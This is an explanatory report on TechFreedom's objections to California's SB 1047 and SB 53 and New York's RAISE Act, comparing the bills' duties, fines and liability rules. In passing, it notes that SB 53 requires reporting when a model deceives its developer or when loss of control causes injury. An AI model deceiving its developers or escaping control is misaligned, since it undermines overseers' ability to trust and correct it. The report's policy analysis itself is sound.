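# Berin Szóka and TechFreedom on California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act

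## What did the three bills require, and who spoke for TechFreedom?

Berin Szóka is an American lawyer and the president of TechFreedom, a Washington think tank that works on technology law. Since 2024 TechFreedom has taken part in a dispute over how far a state should regulate companies that build the most powerful AI. A state could require those companies to guard against disaster before they release a model, make them pay for harm afterwards, or only make them publish how they handle the risks.

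California's governor vetoed SB 1047 in September 2024. California's SB 53 became law a year later, and New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education Act, the RAISE Act, followed in December 2025. All three bills concern frontier models, which are general-purpose AI models trained with more computing power than a threshold set in the bill.

### Szóka and TechFreedom

Before founding TechFreedom in 2010, Szóka practised telecommunications and internet law and directed the Center for Internet Freedom at the Progress & Freedom Foundation, another think tank, according to Lawfare's contributor page, *Berin Szóka*. He is still TechFreedom's president but no longer works from Washington. According to a more recent profile, Tech Policy Press' *Berin Szóka*, he covers transatlantic internet law from Europe while writing a doctoral thesis at Dublin City University on the far right and content moderation.

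Web and news searches found no statement by Szóka himself on SB 1047, SB 53 or the RAISE Act, though he may well have commented on his social media or in TechFreedom's newsletter or podcast, which the searches did not cover. The statements on record come from TechFreedom and its lawyers. TechFreedom signed a letter asking California's governor to veto SB 1047, announced in Chamber of Progress' *Tech Coalition Urges Newsom to Veto AI Bill* (2024), and another opposing the RAISE Act, which appears in R Street Institute's *Coalition Urges New York Lawmakers to Avoid Heavy-Handed AI Mandates*. Neil Chilson signed the New York letter in his own name, while TechFreedom signed as an organisation. Coalition letters show what each signatory endorsed, but not who wrote them. As TechFreedom's president, Szóka presumably agrees with what it signs.

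Szóka's best-documented position on a related question concerns Section 230, the federal law that shields online services from liability for what their users post. InfluenceWatch's profile *TechFreedom* reports that he and the organisation support the law as it stands. This is fairly weak evidence that he would also oppose liability for misuse, meaning a rule that holds a model's developer responsible for harm other people cause with the model, because Section 230 deals with content that users supply and a language model produces its own.

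TechFreedom's mission statement, *About*, is optimistic about technology and treats the future as a process of trial and error that nobody can design from above. It calls for simple rules that "focus on clear harms" and leave people free to experiment. Someone who holds that view has an obvious reason to dislike a law that makes developers guard against hypothetical disasters in advance, but it is less obvious how they should view a law that mostly requires paperwork.

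The documented facts about TechFreedom's funding predate SB 1047 by several years. InfluenceWatch, which calls the organisation libertarian-leaning, gives its 2020 revenue as $1,262,215, nearly all of it from contributions, up from about $531,000 in 2013. Donors in 2019 included the Charles Koch Institute and the National Association of Broadcasters. The profile also names Google and Facebook as supporters, and lists TechFreedom among the groups that receive the largest contributions from Google's US policy team. Google's support matters here because Google builds frontier models. But these records don't show who paid for TechFreedom's work on the three bills, or whether any donor influenced it.

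Three lawyers have done most of TechFreedom's talking about AI, and Andy Jung is the main one. The staff list calls him AI Policy Counsel, though he signs his articles as associate counsel. He criticises people on both sides of politics. In *Trump's Two-Faced AI Policy*, Jung (2026) accused the Trump administration of preaching deregulation while punishing the AI company Anthropic for limiting military use of its models. James Dunstan, the senior counsel, spoke alongside Jung when TechFreedom filed comments with the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy on federal rules that hold back AI. Dunstan discussed the powers of the Federal Communications Commission, and Jung discussed those of the Federal Trade Commission.

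The third, Corbin Barthold, has left TechFreedom. He was still its Internet Policy Counsel on 23 March 2026, when TechFreedom's *Recent Posts* (2026) announced his paper arguing that the First Amendment protects what AI systems produce. NetChoice, a technology trade association that also signed both coalition letters, has since hired him as a senior litigation fellow, so anything he writes there is part of NetChoice's record.

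### SB 1047: duties before release

State Senator Scott Wiener wrote SB 1047 to prevent "critical harm", the bill's term for large-scale harm such as mass casualties. While the bill was awaiting the governor's decision, Kohler (2024) observed in *All Eyes on Sacramento* that it had become the subject of a national argument about innovation, safety and whether a single state should regulate AI at all.

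Its duties began before training, according to a law-firm summary on Inside Global Tech. The developer first needed cybersecurity protections against theft, misuse and unsafe modification of the model, the ability to shut the model down completely and promptly, and a written safety and security protocol. Throughout, the developer had to take reasonable care, the standard American courts apply in ordinary negligence cases, to keep the model from causing critical harm.

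The California Legislature's *SB 1047* barred a developer from offering a model for commercial or public use if it posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm. The developer also could not use such a model itself, except to train it, evaluate it or comply with the law. The developer had to keep an unredacted copy of its protocol for as long as the model was available plus five years, and give the state attorney general access to that copy.

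The bill also provided for outside audits, and the attorney general could sue. An analysis of an earlier version by the California Assembly shows how much else lawmakers had loaded onto it along the way:

- third-party audits, which at that stage would have begun in 2028
- "know your customer" checks by the operators of large computer clusters, who also had to be able to cut off a customer's training run
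- protection for whistleblowers
- CalCompute, a public computing cluster

Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed SB 1047 in September 2024. According to Fortune (2024), he objected that the bill applied stringent standards "to even the most basic functions" if a large system performed them. He wanted a future bill to focus on AI in high-risk settings, where it makes critical decisions or uses sensitive data. Although he had objected to regulating by model size, the successor bill kept that approach and changed the list of duties.

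### SB 53: publish a plan, then follow it

After the veto, Newsom convened a working group of experts, which published its final report in June 2025. One member was Fei-Fei Li, an AI scientist who had opposed SB 1047. According to Transformer's *California's latest AI safety bill might stand a chance*, the group's recommendations mostly mirrored the policies Newsom had just rejected, but the report had no serious discussion of legal liability. SB 1047 would have held large companies liable for catastrophic harms that their models caused. SB 53, also by Wiener, took up the working group's recommendations and relied on transparency. A California Assembly committee analysis described the bill as "much narrower than its predecessor" and its approach as very light-touch.

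Newsom signed SB 53 on 29 September 2025 and called it a blueprint for other states, according to Future of Privacy Forum's *California’s SB 53*. The law places heavier duties on "large frontier developers", which are companies that have trained a model using more than 10^26 computing operations (a one followed by 26 zeros) and have revenue above $500 million, a threshold given in the California Legislature's (2025) bill analysis. A start-up with less revenue that trained such a model would be a frontier developer but not a large one, and would have lighter duties.

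Under SB 53, a large developer must write a framework for managing catastrophic risk, publish it and comply with it. Latham & Watkins' *California Assumes Role as Lead US Regulator of AI* (2025) treats this as the law's main requirement, together with transparency reports on individual models and regular reporting to the state. The basic transparency report is not demanding. Inside Global Tech's summary of SB 1047 contained a long list of controls, while Goodwin's (2025) list for SB 53 includes the model's release date, the languages it supports, its intended uses, restrictions on its use and a way for users to contact the developer. Large developers must add summaries of their catastrophic-risk assessments, the results and the role of any outside parties. They can put all of this in the model card or system card, the technical document that AI companies commonly publish with a new model.

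Incidents are a separate matter. Davis Wright Tremaine (2025) set out the events that count as a "critical safety incident":

- unauthorised access to a model's weights (the numbers that make up a trained model), or theft or alteration of them, that results in death or bodily injury
- harm from a catastrophic risk that has come to pass
- loss of control of a model that causes death or bodily injury

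A developer has 15 days after discovering such an incident to report it, or 24 hours if people are in imminent danger. In most of these incidents, someone has already been hurt, so developers will rarely have to report one.

SB 53 requires developers to publish their frameworks and transparency reports, but they tell the state about incidents and internal risks in private. Incident reports go to California's Office of Emergency Services, and the bill exempts them from the state's public records law. The same exemption covers the summaries that large developers submit confidentially about the risks of using their own models internally. From 1 January 2027, the office must produce a yearly report with anonymised, aggregated information.

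SB 53 also protects whistleblowers and keeps the plan for a public computing cluster. The attorney general enforces it, with civil penalties of up to $1 million per violation. According to another analysis from the California Legislature, a large developer can be penalized for failing to publish a required document, making a prohibited statement, or failing to comply with its own framework. The last of these goes a step beyond disclosure, because it holds the company to what it wrote, though the state does not dictate how safe a model has to be. A cautious lawyer might respond by promising very little, and SB 53 leaves developers a good deal of room to do that.

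### The RAISE Act: from a release ban towards the California model

New York's bill changed more than California's second bill did, so it matters which version a critic was discussing. State Senator Andrew Gounardes and Assembly member Alex Bores sponsored the New York bill. The encyclopedia entry *Responsible AI Safety and Education Act* dates its introduction to 5 March 2025 and gives the final bill numbers as S6953-B and A6453-B. In New York, a B marks the second amended print, so lawmakers had revised the March text twice by the time they voted.

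New York's legislature passed the RAISE Act on 12 June 2025. According to the Center for AI Safety's summary, this version would require developers to publish a safety plan and hold back models that posed an unreasonable risk. The Center judged that the act would be the most significant state AI law in the country if the governor signed it. Tech Brew's *New York could be on the verge of a milestone AI safety* (2025) also described a ban on releasing models with catastrophic risk. This pre-deployment duty is close in substance to the release ban in SB 1047.

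The plain-language *Guide to the RAISE Act* describes the rest of the June text. The bill covered models that cost more than $100 million to train or exceeded a set amount of computing power. It defined critical harm as the death or serious injury of at least 100 people, or at least $1 billion in damage, with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear attacks as the main worry. A developer had to implement safeguards, publish a redacted version of its safety protocol and show state officials the full one on request. The attorney general would enforce the law with fines.

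Governor Kathy Hochul waited six months before signing the RAISE Act on 19 December 2025. The law firm Mintz (2026) wrote that it placed new transparency, safety and incident-reporting obligations on developers of large frontier models. Eight days before she signed, President Trump issued an executive order aimed at overriding state AI laws. *Trump Signs Executive Order to Preempt State AI Laws* (Arroyo, 2025) includes SB 53 among its examples of such laws.

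The wording of the RAISE Act could still change after the governor signed it. New York governors often sign a bill on the understanding that the legislature will then pass a "chapter amendment" with the changes they negotiated, and for the RAISE Act that amendment was bill A9449. By February 2026, *With the RAISE Act, New York Aligns With California on Frontier AI* (Phillips-Robins and Singer, 2026) had described the two states' laws as differing in "minor but meaningful ways" and had stressed their "overwhelming convergence". SB 53 has no release ban, so if New York's law had converged on it that closely, the ban in the June version had probably been removed or greatly weakened. This is an inference from the comparison, and only the text of A9449 can confirm it. The audit rule in each New York version and the size of the fines are also unconfirmed.

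| | SB 1047 (California) | SB 53 (California) | RAISE Act as passed, June 2025 | RAISE Act as signed and amended |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who it covers | Developers of the largest models | Frontier developers; heavier duties above $500 million in revenue | Developers of models above a training-cost or computing threshold | Large frontier developers; exact threshold unconfirmed |
| Safety plan | Written protocol, open to the attorney general | Published framework, which the developer must follow | Protocol published in redacted form, full version for officials | Transparency and safety duties close to SB 53's |
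| Ban on release | Yes, for unreasonable risk of critical harm | No | Yes, for unreasonable risk | Probably dropped or weakened (inference) |
| Shutdown capability | Yes | No | Unconfirmed | Unconfirmed |
| Outside audits | Yes | No, but developers describe any outside role in risk assessments | Unconfirmed | Unconfirmed |
| Enforcement | Suits by the attorney general | Attorney general; up to $1 million per violation | Attorney general; fines | Amounts unconfirmed |
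| Outcome | Vetoed September 2024 | Signed 29 September 2025 | Passed 12 June 2025 | Signed 19 December 2025; amendment A9449 |

SB 1047 never took effect. SB 53 has applied since 1 January 2026, according to Longterm Wiki's *SB 53*. The RAISE Act is law in New York, but the date its duties begin to bind developers also needs to be checked against the amended text.

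## What did TechFreedom object to in the RAISE Act, and was it the same as in SB 1047?

TechFreedom signed a letter against SB 1047 in August 2024 and another against the RAISE Act in May 2025. Four other organisations signed both: Chamber of Progress, Engine, NetChoice and the R Street Institute. They made the same central objection each time, that a state should target people who misuse AI and not the companies that develop it. Their other arguments changed, and some of those in the second letter don't fit the RAISE Act.

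### The objections to SB 1047

The August 2024 letter to Governor Newsom about SB 1047, in the copy published by NetChoice (2024), has eight signatories. They granted that the bill's supporters had accepted several amendments in good faith, but wrote that no amendment could cure a bill that "regulates model development instead of misuse". They answered the bill's duty of reasonable care by quoting eight of California's members of Congress, who said that nobody can expect developers "to completely control what end users do with their products". They wanted laws that hold bad actors directly responsible, and noted that the legislature had already advanced several.

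They also called the harms "entirely theoretical" and the bill's scope unclear. A state agency could revise the definition of a covered model, and the cost threshold depended on the average market price of cloud computing. Large buyers negotiate their own prices, so a developer might not know whether the law applied to it.

TechFreedom's other contribution that month was a Reason article, *California's AI Bill Threatens To Derail Open-Source Innovation*, about models that anyone may download, modify and pass on. TechFreedom lists the article as its own work, but it is unconfirmed which of its lawyers wrote it. SB 1047 held developers responsible for "derivatives" of their models, including copies that others had retrained or combined with other software. The author expected developers to keep their models closed rather than risk a lawsuit, and complained that the bill gave no concrete guidance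 on which safeguards would be enough. A federal report of July 2024 had advised against immediately restricting the release of model weights.

This was the most precise of the 2024 objections. The same duty of care is a heavier burden for a company that has released a model's weights, because it can't monitor how people use the model or cut them off, as a company running the model on its own servers can.

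### Which version of the RAISE Act the coalition opposed

R Street Institute's *Multi association letter RAISE Act* (2025) is dated 12 May 2025 and addressed to the leaders of both houses in Albany. The Senate bill still had its original wording then, since its two amended texts date from 3 and 10 June, according to BillTrack50's *NY S06953* (2025). The letter's details also match the Assembly bill of 5 March, including the section number of the audit requirement. The signatories were therefore opposing a tougher bill than the one the legislature passed a month later.

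### Audits and approval before release

The signatories described the RAISE Act as a "prophylactic, pre-deployment regulatory regime". They argued that AI development moves by rapid testing and refinement, and that audits and testing protocols would slow it down, especially at young companies that could not afford the compliance work. They mentioned that New York has more than 2,000 AI start-ups.

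As introduced, the *Responsible AI Safety and Education Act* did require a large developer, before deploying a frontier model, to publish a safety protocol, record its tests in enough detail for outsiders to repeat them, and put safeguards in place. It also contained the release ban. The audit, however, was an annual check on the company, so a developer could release a model without waiting for the next audit.

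The signatories also suggested that the bill might require "affirmative approval" before a developer introduced or significantly updated a model. The original text did not require this. The developer would judge the risk itself and send the attorney general a redacted copy of its protocol, which the attorney general could not approve or reject. The closest the attorney general could come to a veto was asking a court for an injunction after a violation.

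The bill's definition of a large developer weakens the worry about young companies, because it covered only companies that had spent more than $100 million on computing to train frontier models. Alex Bores, the Assembly sponsor, estimated in the podcast interview *The RAISE Act*, from The Cognitive Revolution, that this meant a single-digit number of companies, or perhaps slightly more. A rich start-up could still be among them. Transformer's *An intense battle over the RAISE Act is entering its final stretch* gives the example of Safe Superintelligence, Ilya Sutskever's company, which may be doing large training runs without earning revenue. For nearly all of the 2,000 start-ups, any harm would have been indirect, through slower access to other companies' models.

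Bores compared the audits to SOC 2, a common outside review of a company's information security, and said that the companies his bill covered already demand SOC 2 reports from their suppliers. He called third-party audits "really core to the bill", but lawmakers removed the audit requirement before the June vote. MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations* notes that neither state's final law has one. A later bill in the New York State Assembly would add third-party verifiers to check whether developers comply with their own safety frameworks.

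The release ban stayed in the bill longer than the audit requirement and was still in the June version. The chapter amendment, the New York State Assembly's bill A9449, replaces the whole article and has no such ban. It does add a requirement that the original lacked. A large developer may not develop, deploy or operate a frontier model in New York without filing a disclosure statement and paying a share of the regulator's costs. The statement covers information such as the company's addresses, owners and contacts, so the requirement is closer to registration than to approval of a model.

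### Misuse, and the carmaker comparison

The coalition objected that liability for misuse would require a developer to anticipate "the myriad ways third parties might misuse the technology", even through applications that other companies had built on its model. The signatories compared this to holding a carmaker responsible "for every accident on the road".

The original bill was much narrower than that. A critical harm had to cause at least 100 casualties or $1 billion in damage, and it had to come about through either a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon or a model that acted with limited human intervention and did something that would be a crime if a person did it. When a person inflicted the harm, the developer was responsible only if its activities had made that "substantially easier or more likely". A closer comparison would be a carmaker whose defective design contributed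 to a disaster.

State Senator Andrew Gounardes, the Senate sponsor, also used a car analogy. TechRepublic's *RAISE Act* quotes him asking, "Would we let automakers sell a car with no brakes?" In National Law Review's *The Coming Battle Over New York's RAISE Act* (2025), the car lacks seatbelts and airbags instead. His comparison has a weakness too, because engineers know how to build and test brakes, but nobody has an equally dependable safeguard for a language model. Nathan Labenz, who interviewed Bores for the podcast, asked how a developer could know that it had tested thoroughly enough. Bores replied that the law often relies on what a reasonable person would do, and admitted that this answer was unsatisfying.

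The signatories could have made stronger arguments than the carmaker comparison. "More likely" is a loose test for a general-purpose tool, since a capable model makes many things more likely. The original bill also voided contracts that shifted a developer's liability to its customers, so a developer could not protect itself through its terms of use. The signatories didn't mention that clause.

Lawmakers tightened the test before they voted. Under the June version of the *Responsible AI Safety and Education Act*, a developer was responsible for harm that another person inflicted only if three things were true:

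- the developer's activities were a substantial factor in the harm
- the other person's conduct was a reasonably foreseeable and probable consequence of those activities
- a different design, better security or better safety protocols could reasonably have prevented or reduced the harm

The amended bill dropped the clause on contracts and made clear that the act gave private parties no right to sue. NetChoice (2025) repeated the misuse argument in a veto request that June, this time using the examples of a speeding driver and a criminal who writes a fraudulent letter with a word processor. The objection was much weaker by then, though the attorney general could still have sued a developer that failed to take appropriate safeguards. It has very little force against A9449, which lets the state penalise a large developer for failing to publish or report what the law requires, making false or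 misleading statements, or breaking its own framework. Another person's crime is not in itself a violation by the developer.

The remaining disagreement is one of principle. The coalition proposed instead to regulate specific misuses, enforce existing laws, and encourage safety research and industry best practice. This approach is sensible for something like fraud, because the police can look for the fraudster and a developer can't foresee every scam.

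The coalition's argument works less well for critical harm. The threat of punishment may not deter someone who is prepared to kill hundreds of people, and the culprit may be beyond the reach of law enforcement. Bores said that the bill's phrase "sophisticated actors" included foreign states. The developer may also be the only party able to act before the attack. When a model causes harm without meaningful human involvement, there may be no misuser to punish. The RAISE Act expressly covered that case, which the argument does not address.

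### Fines

In the original bill, fines could reach 5% of the total computing cost of training a developer's frontier models for a first violation, and 15% for later ones. The maximum for a first violation was therefore $5 million for a developer that had spent $100 million, and $50 million for one that had spent $1 billion. The signatories objected that this "penalizes the very resources that drive AI research and development". That is a little unfair, since a developer that obeyed the law would pay nothing however much it spent, but two companies could have owed very different amounts for the same breach.

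They also said the bill tied fines to headcount, which seems to be a misreading. The bill had a penalty of up to $10,000 "per employee", but only for violations of its whistleblower section, and the money went to the employee who suffered retaliation. Nothing suggests the penalty rose with the size of the workforce. Bores thought the sum was far too small and called the protection "super weak". Lawmakers later deleted the whole whistleblower section.

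The June version replaced the percentages with caps of $10 million and $30 million, which equal the old maximums for a developer that had spent exactly $200 million. The change lowered the maximum fines for developers that had spent more than that and doubled them for a developer that had only just crossed the $100 million threshold. Bores had already agreed in the podcast, recorded a little over a month before the session ended, that the maximum was $30 million, so the sponsors had probably settled on fixed caps around the time the coalition wrote. A9449 cut the caps to $1 million and $3 million.

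### Are the harms theoretical?

The coalition called the RAISE Act premature. The signatories wrote that a sweeping proposal needs a clear goal, a rationale, and a case that its benefits outweigh its costs, and that this bill fell short on all three. Chamber of Progress later made much the same complaint in a letter to Governor Hochul.

Bores's rationale for the bill was that a company that is behind its competitors has a reason to skip the tests in its own safety plan. He told Transformer that AI companies had not honored the spirit of their 2023 commitments to the White House and had released models without public safety documentation.

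On costs and benefits, the sponsors mainly argued that the cost was low. Gounardes (2025), in *Sen. Gounardes and Asm. Bores*, pointed out that Amazon, Microsoft, OpenAI and dozens of other developers had signed the European Union's voluntary code of practice for AI. Bores, in *The RAISE Act can stop the AI industry’s race to the bottom*, wrote that regulation of Wall Street had "formalized what responsible companies already do". This is good evidence that developers could carry out such safety duties, but weaker evidence of a benefit, because requiring what companies already do affects only those that would otherwise have stopped or never started.

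The benefit also depends on how real the danger is. In 2024 the coalition wrote that there were "no real-world examples" of third parties misusing these models to cause mass casualties. It also quoted a summary of new academic research that concluded language models "cannot learn independently or acquire new skills" and so posed no existential threat.

That research was already irrelevant in 2024. SB 1047 dealt with mass casualties and large-scale damage, which fall far short of human extinction, and a model does not need to learn anything independently to help a person build a weapon.

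More evidence about AI's capabilities and risks has appeared since 2024. Americans for Responsible Innovation, which wants stronger rules than SB 53's, collected some of it in 2025. Newsom's working group reported that evidence that models could help novices with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons had grown in the few months between its draft and final reports. Several developers warned of increased biological risk from their models, and several found people using their models in cyberattacks. According to TechRepublic, OpenAI said its models were close to being able to help people without expertise make known biological threats. A Gounardes press release linked to reports by OpenAI and Microsoft on malicious uses of AI. By 2026, AI agents were completing long software tasks with little supervision, which is hard to reconcile with the 2024 account of what language models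 could not do.

The coalition's narrow statement about mass casualties still holds, because the biological warnings are judgements about risk and none of these sources describes a mass-casualty attack carried out with a model's help. But the cyberattacks happened, so "entirely theoretical" is no longer a fair description of the danger. The sponsors also sometimes blurred the issue. On the day of the coalition's letter, Gounardes (2025), in *Sen. Gounardes & AM Bores*, warned that AI systems can "fail, discriminate, manipulate, and cause real harm". Discrimination is a real problem, but the RAISE Act did not deal with it.

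### Empire AI and reach beyond New York

The signatories thought the bill was inconsistent because, they wrote, it exempted Empire AI, a project that supports AI research at New York's universities. They questioned why any frontier models should be exempt if such models are inherently dangerous.

The original text exempts accredited colleges and universities to the extent that they are doing academic research. It does not name Empire AI, and it is not obvious whether a consortium of universities would qualify. Bores explained the exemption by saying that academic researchers don't face the same commercial temptation to skip a safety plan. That is a reason to worry less about universities, but a university's model could be stolen or involved in an accident as easily as a company's. The objection has since become more accurate, because A9449 exempts the Empire AI consortium by name.

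The coalition was also right that the original bill had no clause limiting it to New York. The signatories feared that it would reach developers with no direct business ties to the state and make New York "a de facto national regulator". Bores said openly that a model's presence in a New York app store would be enough for the bill to apply, and that anyone who wanted access to the state's market would have to comply.

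The June version limited the act to models developed, deployed or operating "in whole or in part" in New York, and A9449 keeps that wording. This formally answers the complaint, but a developer that offers its model across the United States is still covered, wherever its offices are. The patchwork argument for leaving the subject to Congress rests on the same fact.

### What changed between the two letters

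In 2025 the signatories made almost the same objection to regulating AI development in the RAISE Act as in SB 1047, and again predicted that the bill would drive innovation away. They expressed weaker doubts about the danger. They still mentioned "unpredictable or theoretical harms", but they cited no research on the limits of language models and no longer pointed to the lack of real-world examples. Instead, they asked the bill's supporters to prove a benefit.

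TechFreedom had focused on open source in 2024, but its New York letter does not mention it. The issue remained because the RAISE Act required developers to test whether others could modify a model or combine it with other software in dangerous ways. The AI Alliance (2025), which represents open-source developers, raised it with New York's legislative leaders on 10 June. Bores argued that the bill treated open and closed models alike, and he asked whether critics believed that every capability, however dangerous, should be open to all. Labenz replied that equal treatment still makes open release harder, because a developer loses control of the weights once they are released. Bores said that he did not want to shut down open source and that lawmakers could amend the law if it had that effect. Scott Wiener had given a similar assurance about SB 1047 in 2024, telling a sceptical audience "I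 support open source", according to Understanding AI's *A California bill could seriously limit open-weight AI models*.

The coalition also dropped its complaint about cloud prices, although the original RAISE Act used the same "average market prices of cloud compute" to decide which models it covered. The June version changed this to average published prices, which are easier to check. The coalition did not repeat its 2024 warning against following Europe's example or its disappointment that California's public computing cluster had shrunk to a feasibility study.

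The arguments about fines, Empire AI and reach beyond New York were new. The objection to audits was new to the letters, but TechFreedom's Reason article had already listed audits among SB 1047's burdens, along with the duty to report safety incidents within 72 hours. The coalition did not object to the RAISE Act's own 72-hour reporting duty or to its duty to publish a safety protocol. Its only complaint about paperwork was that "fixed documentation criteria" might become obsolete, and it made no compelled-speech argument of the kind NetChoice has raised elsewhere. The coalition's case, which TechFreedom signed, was against the bill's liability provisions and pre-deployment duties rather than its disclosure requirements.

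## Did TechFreedom oppose SB 53, and do its earlier objections apply to a disclosure law?

Searches found no statement on SB 53 by TechFreedom or Szóka. The searches did not cover TechFreedom's Substack, its website from mid-2025 onwards, or the joint letters that groups sent to Sacramento that summer, so a statement may exist. If TechFreedom said nothing, that would not show whether it accepted or disliked the bill.

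The legislature's records don't show whether TechFreedom opposed SB 53. The Assembly's privacy committee listed supporters and opponents in its analyses of July and 11 September 2025, and TechFreedom isn't listed in either. But of the five organisations that signed both coalition letters, only Chamber of Progress registered its opposition; Engine, NetChoice and the R Street Institute are also missing from the lists. The committee warned in September that some groups might not have had time to update their positions after late amendments. TechFreedom had addressed its SB 1047 letter to the governor, and it could easily have sent a similar letter on SB 53 after the September analysis, since Newsom signed the bill 18 days after that analysis.

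The closest thing to a TechFreedom comment on SB 53 is a podcast episode. The Washington Legal Foundation's page *The State of AI Regulation* (2025) dates the recording to 24 July 2025, when SB 53 had just acquired its main disclosure duties. Corbin Barthold, then at TechFreedom, interviewed Matt Perault, head of AI policy at the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz. The topics listed for Tech Policy Podcast's *The State of AI Regulation* include "Regulate outcomes, not models?" and "'Transparency': so hot right now". The list doesn't name SB 53, though they may well have discussed it. Another episode, *AI Policy Potpourri (Part Two)*, has the topic "600 state AI bills (might be 600 too many)", which suggests impatience with state legislation in general.

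Opposition to SB 1047 does not reliably predict what someone thought of SB 53. Tran (2025) reported in *Governing Frontier AI* that OpenAI, Meta, Google and Chamber of Progress lobbied against SB 53. But several critics of SB 1047 praised the later bill, including Martin Casado, a partner at Andreessen Horowitz, and Dean Ball, a former White House adviser on AI. The Senate's 37–0 vote for SB 53 came before lawmakers added the duties on frontier developers.

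### What TechFreedom told the federal government in March 2025

TechFreedom had set out its general view of AI regulation a few months earlier, in comments to the National Science Foundation on the Trump administration's planned AI Action Plan. It announced the comments on its news page on 17 March 2025. They do not respond to SB 53, which then dealt with whistleblowers and a public computing cluster.

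In TechFreedom's summary of the comments, Andy Jung said the plan should dispel the "widespread myth" that nobody regulates AI. He wanted the Department of Justice, the Federal Trade Commission and other agencies to use their existing powers against AI practices that harm consumers, "rather than creating new rules for AI". SB 53 conflicts with this advice because even a light disclosure law is a new rule. Jung was addressing the federal government, though, and existing consumer law is a poor substitute for a duty to disclose. An agency can punish a company for lying about its safety testing, but that does not require companies to publish anything about it.

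Jung also asked agencies to judge open models by their marginal risk, meaning the risk they add to what closed models or other technologies already pose. Newsom's working group recommended the same approach, and SB 53 goes some way towards it by excluding risks from information that is publicly available in a similar form from a source other than a foundation model. The developer of an open model therefore can't rely on this exclusion by showing that a rival's model already gives the same answer, which is one of the comparisons Jung wanted.

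His third request was that the plan protect the free speech rights of AI companies. He mainly worried that the government would decide which AI outputs are biased or "ideological", and preferred to leave accuracy to competition and voluntary standards. A lawyer could extend this argument to a law that requires companies to publish safety plans, though that would be a different complaint.

### Liability and duties before release

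The searches found nothing in which TechFreedom compares SB 53 with its earlier objections. The comparison below is therefore an inference from the coalition letters and the Reason article, and TechFreedom's lawyers might reach a different conclusion.

SB 53 removes the main objection, liability for misuse. California cannot penalise a developer simply because a customer committed a crime with its model. Winshell (2025), in *California’s AI Safety Law Beats New York’s to Finish Line*, described the law as having traded away safety and liability provisions after industry lobbying. Developers must still consider misuse, because the bill's definition of catastrophic risk includes expert-level help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. A victim's lawyer might also cite a developer's breach of its own framework in an ordinary negligence case, but that case would rest on existing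 law, which is what the coalition wanted states to use.

Most of the pre-deployment burden is gone as well. SB 53 has no release ban, and the final text drops the independent audits that would have begun in 2030. A developer must still publish its transparency report before or when it releases a model, but the state does not review the report or approve the release.

Americans for Responsible Innovation complained in *Why SB 53 Would Be Inadequate As A Federal Standard* (2025) that a company could identify a substantial catastrophic risk in a deployed system and have no duty to mitigate it. The law doesn't directly impose such a duty, but it does require the developer's framework to describe how the developer applies mitigations and how it reviews them when deciding on a release. The developer must then follow that framework, so a company that promises thorough testing has in effect given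 itself a duty to test before deployment. TechFreedom could object that this punishes the most careful companies.

### Small firms, unclear scope and open models

The objection about small firms applies only weakly to SB 53. A start-up that trains no model above the computing threshold has no duties under the law. A start-up that does train one must follow the rules on incidents, whistleblowers and false statements, but otherwise has only the lighter duties until its revenue passes $500 million. Lawmakers had raised that revenue threshold from $100 million.

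The trade groups still asking for changes in September made nearly the opposite complaint. The California Chamber of Commerce, TechNet and the Computer & Communications Industry Association argued that a small company could build a dangerous model and escape the heavier duties. They gave the Chinese company DeepSeek as an example and quoted the working group's warning against thresholds based on company size. A single revenue test could not satisfy both this complaint and the coalition's worry about start-ups.

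SB 53 mostly resolves the 2024 complaint about scope. A developer can count the computing operations in a training run and look up its own revenue, and neither figure depends on the market price of cloud computing. Earlier versions let the attorney general redefine who was covered. In the final bill, the California Department of Technology can only recommend that the legislature change the definition.

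It is less clear what a covered company has to do. The company must judge which risks are "foreseeable and material" and whether a model could "materially contribute" to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage. It must also report when a model deceives its developer, outside a test designed to provoke this, in a way that shows "materially increased catastrophic risk". Two honest engineers could disagree about whether that had happened. The bill exempts reasonable, good-faith statements from its ban on misleading ones. This protects a company that describes a risk wrongly, but not one that wrongly decides an incident is too minor to report.

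Of the five objections, the one about open models applies most to SB 53, though in a much weaker form. SB 53 has no equivalent of SB 1047's duty of care for modified copies, so a company can release its weights without becoming responsible for everything that others do with them. But in September the three trade groups were still asking for a clause stating that a developer's duties end once an unaffiliated party has substantially modified the model. Without that clause, a developer might have to report an incident involving a copy it doesn't control. The deadline runs from when the developer discovers the incident, so a developer doesn't break the law by failing to report one it never heard about. The uncertainty is still a disadvantage of releasing a model openly, and a company that keeps its weights private largely avoids it.

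### Can California make a company publish its safety plan?

A disclosure law can be challenged as compelled speech, an objection that the coalition letters did not make. The First Amendment limits the government's power to compel speech as well as to forbid it, and publishing a safety framework is speech. Patrick Hedger, NetChoice's director of policy, raised this objection to the RAISE Act in his June 2025 *Veto request for New York Senate Bill S6953B*. He wrote that making AI companies describe how they "reduce the risk of critical harm" compels them to speak about the harms of AI.

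Hedger relied on *NetChoice v. Bonta*, a 2024 decision of the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court that covers California. The case concerned a California children's privacy law that required online businesses to report on how their services might harm children. The court treated the reports as compelled speech because businesses had to give an opinion on potential harms. California's federal courts would have to follow the decision, but New York's courts would not, because the state is in a different circuit. Hedger's argument is therefore more useful against SB 53 than against the New York bill he was attacking.

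The strength of the argument depends on which test a court applies. The lenient test comes from *Zauderer v. Office of Disciplinary Counsel* (1985), a case about an Ohio lawyer who advertised that clients would owe no legal fees if they lost but did not mention that they might owe court costs. The Supreme Court held that a state may require a business to disclose "purely factual and uncontroversial information" about its services if the rule is reasonably related to the state's interest in preventing deception and is not unjustified or unduly burdensome. The Ninth Circuit has also applied the test to health and safety disclosures.

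In *NIFLA v. Becerra* (2018), the Supreme Court limited that test. California had required licensed clinics that oppose abortion to post a notice about free or low-cost state services, including abortion. The Court held that *Zauderer* did not apply, because the notice concerned the state's services rather than the clinics' own and because abortion is a controversial subject. It also rejected a separate notice for unlicensed clinics, partly because California had not shown that the harm it aimed to prevent was more than hypothetical. But the Court said it was not questioning long-accepted health and safety warnings, or factual and uncontroversial disclosures about commercial products.

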